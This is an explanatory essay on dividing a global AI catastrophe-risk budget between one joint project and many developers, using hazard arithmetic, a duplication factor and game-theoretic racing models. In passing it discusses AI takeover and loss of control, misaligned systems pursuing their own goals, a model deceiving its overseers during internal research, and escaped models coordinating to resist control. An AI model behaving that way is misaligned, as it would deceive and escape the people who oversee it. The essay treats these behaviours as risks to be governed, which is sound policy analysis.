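# Whether a global AI risk budget should go to one joint project or many developers

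## What a global AI risk budget is

A global AI risk budget is a fixed limit on the total risk of catastrophe from AI development worldwide over a stated period. Writers on the subject usually use "catastrophe" to mean an event that humanity could not undo, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control. A world that agreed on a budget would still have to decide who may use it. A single organisation could do all of the most dangerous work on everyone's behalf, or many companies and states could each receive a share of the budget and work separately. The two arrangements may produce very different amounts of progress for the same risk.

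### From one developer's tolerance to a total for the world

The idea comes from risk management in older industries. Aviation regulators set a risk tolerance, a level of risk that nobody may exceed, and engineers design to stay below it. The US Federal Aviation Administration tolerates fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI and want developers to state the tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. When severity is hard to measure, they accept a probability limit on a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that someone uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure.

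Campos and colleagues point out that once the tolerance is a number, one can treat it as a budget that developers may "spend". A developer that wants better coding ability might allocate more of its budget to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for monitoring AI risk, applies the same idea to a single AI system, dividing its budget among its datasets, hardware and models. One component can exceed its share while the total stays within budget because another uses less than its share, so an assessor has to check each component as well as the total.

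Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI, and they think regulators should set it by democratic means. But the budget in their illustration belongs to a single developer, which leaves it unclear whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. If society accepts a 1% risk and five developers each use a 1% budget, society faces a risk of nearly 5%. Under a global budget, the world first sets the total and then gives each developer a share, which is the part of the total that developer may use.

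Before anyone can use such a budget, they also need to settle which event it covers and over what period. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the nonprofit AI Futures Project in August 2026, notes in a footnote that an AI takeover would probably happen in stages. An early marker might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one that more than a billion people are dead. The paper leans towards early markers, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one arrives, but it concedes that early markers are vaguer and harder to agree on. The budget needs a set period because a dangerous model remains dangerous for as long as it exists, so a limit without dates would restrict very little.

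### Hazard, and why it adds up

Probabilities are awkward to budget with because independent risks can't simply be added. Suppose two developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The world avoids catastrophe only if both stay safe, which has a 25% chance (50% × 50%), so the total risk is 75%, not 100%.

Hazard avoids the problem. It is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the standard treatment for AI: Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds hazard up over time into a cumulative hazard, H, and turns that into a probability with the formula

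P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. The cumulative hazard H for a given probability P is H = −ln(1 − P).

Cumulative hazards add because survival probabilities multiply. The chance of surviving the first developer is e^(−H₁), the chance of surviving the second is e^(−H₂), and the chance of surviving both is their product, e^(−(H₁ + H₂)). A 50% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.69. Two such risks add up to 1.39, which is a 75% risk, the same as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5. Anyone dividing a budget can therefore give developers shares of cumulative hazard that sum to the total. For small risks, adding the probabilities themselves is almost as accurate (two risks of 1% make 1.99%), but people who write about AI are often discussing large ones.

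Adding up the developers' risks gives the correct total only if assessors count each route to catastrophe once. If a single flaw would make two developers' systems fail together, and assessors count its full risk for both, the total overstates the danger.

Gan also splits hazard into two kinds, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in existence or in use, and it mounts up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far a developer advances, whatever the speed. Write F for capability, h(F) for the state hazard at that capability and k(F) for the step hazard per unit of capability gained. With no safety research, the cumulative hazard of a development path is

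H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

A slower path raises the hazard from waiting and leaves the hazard from development unchanged, so on these terms alone a developer should hurry. Safety research can reverse that conclusion, because Gan assumes that knowledge gained now scales down both kinds of hazard at every later stage. In Gan's numerical scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the outset adds 0.018 of cumulative hazard through waiting but cuts the hazard of the development that follows from 1.386 to 0.493, a reduction about 50 times as large as the increase. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan chose the 8.3% so that the scenario would reproduce a judgement made by the AI Futures Project.

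### A worked example with three companies

The most concrete example of a risk limit for frontier AI so far comes from the AI Futures Project. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. As an illustration, the group supposes that companies going at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from one to the other, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover along the way. Under its proposed regime, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the US government would cap it. The group thinks this could reduce the 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it says, that averages roughly 1% a month.

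A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.39, and a 40% probability to 0.51. The regime removes 63% of the hazard, although it cuts the probability by less than half. Dividing 0.51 equally among the three companies gives each 0.17, which a company incurring 1% risk a month would use up in 17 months.

A monthly rate limits total risk only if the number of months is also fixed, and the post doesn't specify the period over which it averaged the 1% figure. The footnote to that figure covers only what should count as a takeover. The average seems to be over the 18 months at full speed, the only duration in the example, since dividing the cumulative hazard of 0.51 by three companies and 18 months gives 0.95% per company per month. But that is an odd period to use, because the regime is supposed to lower risk partly by slowing the companies down. Suppose it delayed them by a year, which is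 about the time the group thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted. Development would then take 30 months, and each company would have to average 0.57% a month to keep the total risk at 40%. If each of the three companies instead incurred 1% a month for all 30 months, the cumulative hazard would reach 0.90, which means a 59% chance of catastrophe.

The hazard would also vary over time. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer, so it would set the monthly maximum somewhat above the average. Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. A maximum above the average suits that pattern, but companies that reached it every month would exceed the total budget, so a regulator would need to track the cumulative risk as well as set a monthly limit.

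These inputs are judgements, and Gan cites lower estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have reported medians of 5% to 10%. A total of 40% is far more than most people would knowingly accept. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high" in one sense, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft. The method works for any total. If the total were 1%, each of three companies could have a cumulative hazard of about 0.0034, or roughly 0.02% a month over 18 months.

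### A cap per company and a budget for the world

The limit in this example applies to each company, so it is equivalent to a global budget only while there are exactly three companies. A fourth company that meets the 1% cap adds another 0.17 of cumulative hazard, and the rule doesn't require the first three to reduce theirs. Under a global budget, the first three have to give up part of their shares to make room for the fourth, or the fourth has to stay out.

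The table shows this calculation for 17 months. In the middle column, the cap stays at 1% per company and the total grows. In the last column, the total stays at 40% and is divided equally.

| Number of developers | Total risk if each incurs 1% a month | Monthly hazard each may incur if the total stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 57% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.3% |

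A developer can make the next advance only if its share of the budget covers that advance's entire step hazard. If a regulator keeps admitting developers, the shares will eventually be too small for any of them to do frontier work.

### One joint project or many developers

A joint project is a single organisation, run by several states or firms, that alone may advance the frontier, meaning the highest AI capability yet reached. It holds the entire risk budget for that work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) outlines internal rules for a national version of such a body, whose board would get its legal authority from the US Congress. The board could refuse new training runs, and development would have to halt at defined risk thresholds.

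In the other structure, several organisations stay separate, and each has its own share of the budget and advances its own frontier, the highest capability it has reached. The AI Futures Project's larger international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is closer to this structure. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, it would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Separate developers can still be regulated by a common rule, a limit on speed or risk that binds all of them and can hold them to their shares. A fair comparison gives both structures the same total budget, because comparing a carefully supervised joint project with an unregulated race would mostly measure the value of supervision.

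The better structure is then the one that yields the most benefit, or the most capability, for that total. Capability is easier to measure, but people want benefit, and the two can diverge. Gan gives the example of a lab that spends a year entirely on safety research and then repeats its normal development path, which now needs a smaller fraction of its computing power because the supply has grown. The lab reaches the same final capability a year late, with an 8% chance of catastrophe compared with 75% at full speed. The cumulative hazard is 0.083 instead of 1.386, or about a seventeenth as much for the same capability. But the lab's customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of its services over five. Whether the delayed path is seventeen times better therefore depends on how much those services were worth.

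Work on risk budgets has so far been mostly separate from work on the number of projects. Campos and colleagues write about one developer's budget, the AI Futures Project takes three companies as given, and Gan's study of risk ceilings models a single lab with a rival in the background. The literature on centralised projects discusses who should build advanced AI without fixing a total risk for the builders to share. A second paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), comes closer to joining the two. It varies the number of labs and, in the main version of the model, assigns each of N labs one Nth of the industry's hazard, so an extra lab adds no danger unless it changes how fast the labs go. The total risk in that model still depends on the labs' choices, whereas a fixed budget sets the total in advance and leaves open how much the labs can achieve within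 it.

### Whether anyone has set such a budget

No government has set a global risk budget for AI, and no treaty contains one. Most developers have barely defined their own risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' published safety policies, found none that stated its tolerance as probability times severity. Almost all scored below 10% on defining a tolerance, and the best, Meta, scored 22%. xAI gave figures for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for loss of control.

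Instead of a risk tolerance, companies mostly use capability thresholds, which oblige them to add safeguards once a model can perform certain dangerous tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that these thresholds stand in for risk without stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. Company policies also tend to judge one kind of risk at a time and say little about the total. The paper describes how risk could build up across the industry unnoticed. Some developers measure only the marginal risk of a new model, the danger it adds to what is already available, and they may take a competitor's latest model as the baseline. Each can then honestly report a small increase while the total keeps rising. A global budget would forbid this accumulation, but the paper lists measuring it among the field's unsolved problems.

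International instruments do not set a global AI risk budget. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty based on a computing-power threshold. The White House Accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed and no penalties. There is also no settled view on who should set the budget. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

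Outside AI, a shared risk budget has been tried once on a roughly global scale. In the 1960s, scientists worried that spacecraft would carry microbes from Earth to Mars and ruin the search for life there. In 1969, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, limited the chance of contaminating a planet to one in a thousand over the whole period of exploration, which it assumed would end in 1988. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) explains that the chance per mission, summed over all expected missions, had to stay small. Each spacefaring nation received a fraction of the total and, according to Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (2002), divided it among its own missions. Tennen adds that the limits were scientific self-regulation without the force of law.

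To calculate how much of the overall limit a mission would use, an agency needed the probability that an Earth microbe would grow on Mars, but values published between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In 1984 COSPAR dropped the overall limit and sorted missions into categories by destination and type, each with its own list of precautions. An agency could then look up the precautions for its spacecraft without first agreeing on a probability. Capability thresholds offer AI companies much the same convenience today.

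## How duplicated frontier work uses up a fixed budget

Separate developers tend to build much the same thing. If three companies each train a model that can run a biology laboratory unaided, the world gains that ability roughly once, when the first succeeds. But each company has used part of the risk budget to train a system whose properties nobody knew beforehand. A joint project would train such a system only once. This is the simplest argument for giving one project the whole budget, and it applies even if no developer hurries or cuts corners.

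### Drawing from the urn

One version of the argument comes from online replies to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a paper on whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. A critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, an image Bostrom used for new technologies in general. Some balls are systems that do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned systems that pursue their own goals. People disagree about the share that are misaligned, and better safety research lowers it, but each additional project is another draw. If 5% of the balls are misaligned, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 5% with one draw, about 14% with three and about 40% with ten. The critic wanted a single, tightly controlled project that inspects each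 system closely and uses the safe ones for safety research before drawing again.

The argument holds only if one dangerous system can cause a catastrophe even when good systems already exist. The critic thought it could, because attacking is easier than defending. People are easy to kill, and an AI might gain control by threatening only a few of them. A safe system that arrives three months before a dangerous one would then offer little protection. The paper's authors answered that one good project might make the others safe, for example by sharing a reliable way to align AI or by producing experimental evidence of danger that changed how every company behaved. One of them expected good examples to outweigh bad ones for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI can design weapons that would end civilisation.

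Later systems probably add risk, though less than the urn model implies if earlier systems can help with defence. If the first powerful system could stop all later ones from doing harm, the number of developers would hardly matter. Ten developers whose systems each had a 5% chance of being dangerous would together present a 5% risk, since only the first system would count. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the first system could prevent all later harm. Catastrophic misuse, for instance, could happen long after someone has built and aligned an AGI.

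The urn analogy also has one draw per project, when it should have one per training run. A joint project that trained three candidate systems in parallel and kept the best would draw three times. Merging developers reduces the risk only if the merged project does fewer training runs than the separate developers would have done in total.

### The duplication factor

Draws from an urn are independent, but AI developers have a lot in common, and they may fail for the same reason. Let H₁ be the cumulative hazard that one developer incurs by making a certain advance alone, and let c be the fraction of it that is common to all developers. The common part, cH₁, counts once, however many developers make the advance. The remainder, (1 − c)H₁, arises separately at each developer, so N developers incur it N times. The total is

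H = cH₁ + N(1 − c)H₁ = H₁ × D, where D = c + (1 − c)N.

The duplication factor, D, is the number of times the world incurs the risk of one developer's advance. With N developers, D equals 1 if all the risk is common to them and N if none is. Each extra developer adds 1 − c to D, where c is the share of the risk that is common.

The table gives the result for three developers when H₁ is 0.05. Its last column uses the 40% total from the AI Futures Project's example (a cumulative hazard of 0.51) and assumes that every advance is equally dangerous.

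| Common fraction c | Duplication factor D | Cumulative hazard of the advance | Probability of catastrophe | Advances that fit within a 40% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.15 | 13.9% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 10 |

A joint project corresponds to the bottom row whatever the value of c. It could make ten advances on a budget that three fully independent developers would exhaust after three. If c is 0.5, the three developers could match the joint project only by halving the hazard of every advance.

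Gan's model of competing labs includes both extremes. The main version, in which an extra lab adds no hazard unless the labs change speed, sets D to 1. In an alternative version, each lab's frontier carries a fixed hazard, so D equals N. Three labs at full speed then have a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or 0.46 each. A fourth at the same speed would raise the total to 1.85 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 84%. Even when the labs can adjust their speed to the number of rivals, total risk in this version rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tried. Gan doesn't offer the main version as an estimate of how another real lab would affect the risk, and the true value of D is presumably between 1 and N.

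D could even exceed N. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, making them harder to control than if they acted separately. The formula leaves out such interactions.

### What makes risk common or separate

Shared methods raise c. Suppose every frontier company trains its models with the same technique, and nobody knows whether that technique gives sufficiently capable models a hidden wish to escape. If it always does, the first company to reach that capability suffers the catastrophe. If it never does, the first company's success shows that the others are safe from this danger. Either way, the second and third companies add no further risk from it.

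But a shared flaw has this effect only if it produces the same outcome every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technique is flawed, and that a flawed technique leads to catastrophe in one attempt out of ten. A single attempt then carries a 5% risk. Three attempts carry a 13.6% risk, close to the 14.3% from three independent risks of 5%, so c is only about 0.08. Developers who share all their methods can therefore still duplicate most of the risk if it is a matter of chance which attempts go wrong.

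Differences in security, staff and procedures lower c. Thieves may steal one company's model through a badly configured server that no other company has, or an engineer there may ignore an alarm. The critic who proposed the urn gave theft as an example. If attackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, and a 33% chance against each of three projects because they must split their efforts, they have a 70% chance of stealing at least one. Forethought is less sure that merging would help, because a single project would be harder to steal from but would also give attackers a stronger motive.

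The formula assumes that all developers are equally dangerous, which is probably far from true, since their safety practices differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Suppose the common hazard is 0.02, two careful companies each add 0.01, and a careless one adds 0.08, for a total of 0.12. Merging the two careful companies would lower the total by only 0.01, while excluding the careless one would lower it by 0.08. A joint project run to the careless company's standards would have a hazard of 0.10, only slightly below the total for three separate companies. Some of the expected benefit of a joint project may therefore come from keeping careless developers out, which a licensing system could also do.

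Judging a new model's risk against competitors' models makes sense only if most of the risk is common to them all. Williams and colleagues found this practice in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed each company to weaken its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival. Both companies reasoned that weakening their safeguards in this case would add little to the total risk, which assumes that c is close to 1.

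Williams and colleagues think the answer depends on the type of harm. A terrorist who can already get help from one unsafe model gains little from a second, as long as the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it and can't do more damage by combining the two. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They see even less reason to expect a second model to leave the total risk of loss of control unchanged. If each model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, having two could double the probability. This is only an argument, and nobody has estimated c for frontier AI. If it is right, duplication is worst for AI takeover, which is the danger that the AI Futures Project's risk limit covers.

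### Hazard from running models

The duplication factor applies most naturally to step hazard, the danger of making an advance. State hazard depends on how many systems are running, what people use them for and how long they stay in use. Williams and colleagues note that the risk of accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, is likely to grow with the number of users. The same presumably applies to some catastrophic risks. A joint project serving the whole world might run as many copies of its model as three companies each serving a third of it, in which case the state hazard would be about the same.

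The total hazard therefore depends heavily on the mix of state and step hazard. Gan assumes that each makes up half of the hazard at full speed. If a joint project's hazard of 0.05 divides this way, and half of the step hazard is common to all developers, then three developers incur 0.025 of state hazard and 0.05 of step hazard. The total of 0.075 gives a probability of 7.2%, compared with 9.5% if state hazard were duplicated in the same way.

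Some of the risk grows with the number of organisations, even if the number of users stays the same. Each company stores its own copy of its best model, which a thief could steal, and each uses that model for its own research, where a misaligned system would have its first chance to deceive the people in charge. In this example, the true figure would lie between 7.2% and 9.5%.

### How much frontier work companies repeat

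The best public evidence of duplicated work is how soon rival models reach the same level. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and typically lasted about seven weeks.

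Seven weeks may understate how long rivals take to catch up, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model. But Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows Google releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI releasing o3 sixteen days later, with scores so close that their margins of error overlap. A frontier model takes longer than sixteen days to develop, so the two companies must have been working towards the same level at the same time.

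Rivals have remained close since then. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first company's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's newest model close behind. A month later, both companies had released stronger models, and Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these again took the top two places.

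Developers further back repeat the same advances later. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the leading closed ones since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A risk budget for an 18-month period would therefore have to cover the risk from many of the followers' advances as well as the leaders'. If three companies are level at the frontier and two more pass the same point within the period, N is five.

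Several developers have also separately reached a potentially dangerous level of capability that a single project would have reached only once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

All this evidence is about results, and two companies can get the same score in different ways. There is much less evidence about how far their training runs overlap or how much they spend on repeating each other's work. Companies seldom publish such details, and the AI Futures Project includes the division of computing power in its list of things they could begin to disclose. The dates show that several developers reach each level within weeks or months of one another, but not what fraction of the industry's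 computing power a merger would save.

### What the second developer adds

Repeated work isn't entirely wasted, because rival models differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but came three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so three points amount to about eleven weeks of progress. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared later models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's came first despite weak software engineering, and they considered Anthropic's clever but expensive. Customers benefit from the choice, and competition probably lowers prices. Still, these gains are modest compared with another full share of step hazard, and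 a joint project could adapt one frontier model to several purposes without repeating the most dangerous part of the work.

A more important possibility is that later developers learn from the first one's mistakes. Suppose they avoid a fraction m of the separate hazard because they know what went wrong for the leader. The duplication factor becomes

D = c + (1 − c)[1 + (N − 1)(1 − m)].

With three developers and c at 0.5, D falls from 2 to 1.5 if learning from the leader removes half of the followers' separate hazard. If it removes all of that hazard, D falls to 1, and the followers repeat the work without adding any danger. Learning from the leader can at most reduce the step hazard to what a joint project would incur.

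This can happen only if the world survives the leader's failure and the followers hear about it in time. Short leads and company secrecy both make it harder for them to hear in time. When a model leads by only seven weeks, its closest rival has probably finished most of its training before the leader's problems come to light. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will volunteer details of safety incidents, because it isn't in their competitive interest, although many have begun to give such information to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Williams and colleagues add that companies may keep their safeguards confidential for commercial or security reasons. Teams within a joint project would have less reason to hide failures from one another, unless the project kept them apart for security.

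Knowledge of how to build a capable model seems to spread more easily than knowledge of how to keep it safe. The AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress comes from using algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation saves the follower a lot of work, but it doesn't provide the leader's security, monitoring or experienced staff. It can therefore reduce duplicated effort without removing most of the duplicated risk.

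Publication would help somewhat. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would share one frontier and a single hazard, so D would equal 1. That seems too optimistic for real companies, since each would still train and guard its own system. Gan also acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out some research and reach foreign rivals.

Sharing failures may be more useful for this purpose than sharing discoveries. A government could require whichever company makes an advance first to report what went wrong, and make the others wait until they have acted on the report. Developers are only a few months apart, so the wait need not be long. But the companies would have strong reasons to resist, because a few months is enough to lose the lead.

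## How racing changes the way developers spend their shares

Duplicated work adds risk even if nobody hurries. But companies only weeks apart in development have a reason to hurry, because the first to finish may win most of the customers and investment. A company in this race may train its next model before it understands the current one. Supporters of a joint project hope it would end the race.

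### The original model of a race

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, between 0 (they don't mind who wins) and 1 (they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

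Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

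With enmity (e) and μ both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Each extra team lowers the others' chances of winning, so they have less to lose by making a win dangerous. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for three teams to 33% and removes it for two. Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so extra teams don't add separate chances of disaster, and the whole increase comes from how teams respond to competition.

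If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than precautions, extra teams make the race safer. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. But with μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and they recommended encouraging groups to merge. They also recommended building trust and sharing technology, which would reduce enmity while leaving the teams separate.

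### Why labs race in Gan's model

In Gan's model, competing labs choose how fast to develop AI. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the lab picks a constant percentage for capability research. All the labs are working toward an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because computing power doubles every six months, halving research from 50% of computing power to 25% delays a lab by only four months, from 18 months to 22.

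In the model, delay makes development safer because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. For three labs that put half of their computing power into research, V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. That is a large reduction in danger for one month's wait, but two things stop a lab from waiting.

One incentive to race is the prize for commercial leadership. In Gan's model, every lab that survives is worth B, and the winner also receives a prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

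The other is hazard that the lab doesn't count. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, but each lab considers only its own loss. In the main version of the model, where the N labs split the industry's hazard equally, the danger to everyone falls by V/N if one lab waits a month, but that lab counts only the benefit to itself.

The lab therefore compares V/N with what it loses by arriving a month later. It loses r, the ordinary cost of waiting for money, and κ(N − 1)π/N, the value of its lower chance at the prize. Multiplying everything by N gives the point at which a racing lab stops slowing down:

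V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| V | Cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove | 8.3% a month |
| N | Number of competing labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the cost of waiting a month | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 a month |
| π | The prize as a fraction of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |

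The 8.3% consists of 0.25 points for the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5 for the uncounted hazard and 7.5 for the prize. If a common rule moved all three labs together, no lab would gain or lose ground, and the industry would count the whole hazard. The industry would then keep slowing down until V fell to r, which is 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore wants 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the industry would if it decided jointly.

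The large role of the prize follows partly from how Gan set up the scenario. The 18 months and the 75% risk are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore calculates how much the prize would have to matter to explain a race at that speed, and doesn't predict how fast labs will race.

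### What the race costs for the same capability

Every path in the table below ends at the same capability, so the last column gives its price in cumulative hazard.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to final capability | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% | 1.39 |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 0.06 |
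| Three labs under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 0.63 |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% | 1.68 |

The three racing labs incur 23 times as much hazard as they would under the unlimited common rule, and a little over twice as much as under the rule with a 12-month limit. The smaller ratio is probably the better guide to what a real rule could achieve. The unlimited rule would have labs put about one part in 1,700 of their computing power into capability research for nearly six years, while the supply of chips kept doubling. Companies and governments seem unlikely to agree to that. The rule also maximises the labs' joint profits, which don't include what customers would lose by waiting years for better models, or most of what the world would lose in a catastrophe.

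The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. In Gan's single-lab scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total to 0.51, compared with 0.63 for going steadily slower, although that scenario assumes computing power stops growing during the pause.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of the number of labs. When two labs are racing, they accept a month's delay if it removes at least 5.0% of cumulative hazard. The threshold rises to 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four. Four labs already spend 95% of their computing power on research, the most they can, and the other 5% on safety, so a fifth lab changes nothing. In this version, the industry's hazard at any given speed is the same for two labs as for four, so the increase from 0.76 to 1.68 comes entirely from the labs speeding up.

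Adding labs doesn't always make each lab move faster. If every lab's frontier carries its own fixed hazard, an extra rival no longer reduces the share of the danger that a lab takes into account. Gan's formula for this version gives 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each additional lab gives the others slightly less reason to hurry, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Any further rise in total risk therefore comes from the extra frontiers.

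A lower estimate of the danger weakens the argument without reversing it. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The cumulative hazard falls from 0.29 to 0.04, so it is about seven times as high under racing. The prize also explains less of the difference, 44% on average compared with 65%, and the uncounted hazard explains the rest. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below 12%, although a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

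As with a single lab, the case for slowing down depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Gan finds that if it didn't, V would be negative at every speed, and even a common rule would set the labs' speed as high as possible.

### Whether rivals can hold back by themselves

Labs in Gan's model set their pace once and never react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparations. There is no danger while both firms stay below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, the hazard grows with how far above it that firm is, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

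If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they restrain themselves without any regulator. In between, either outcome is possible. Under restraint, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. Restraint is more likely when safety progresses faster and when the firms are more patient.

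The firms must also expect to earn more by holding back than by growing faster. Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms would grow by 2% a month if both raced, and by 1% a month if both kept to the safety threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they are better off holding back together only if the average hazard from racing, weighted by profits, is above 1% a month. These firms would therefore be willing to run a hazard of just under 1% a month, which adds up to a risk of about 16% over 18 months. Society may tolerate much less. So even firms that understand the danger perfectly can't be relied on to restrain themselves enough to keep development within a risk budget.

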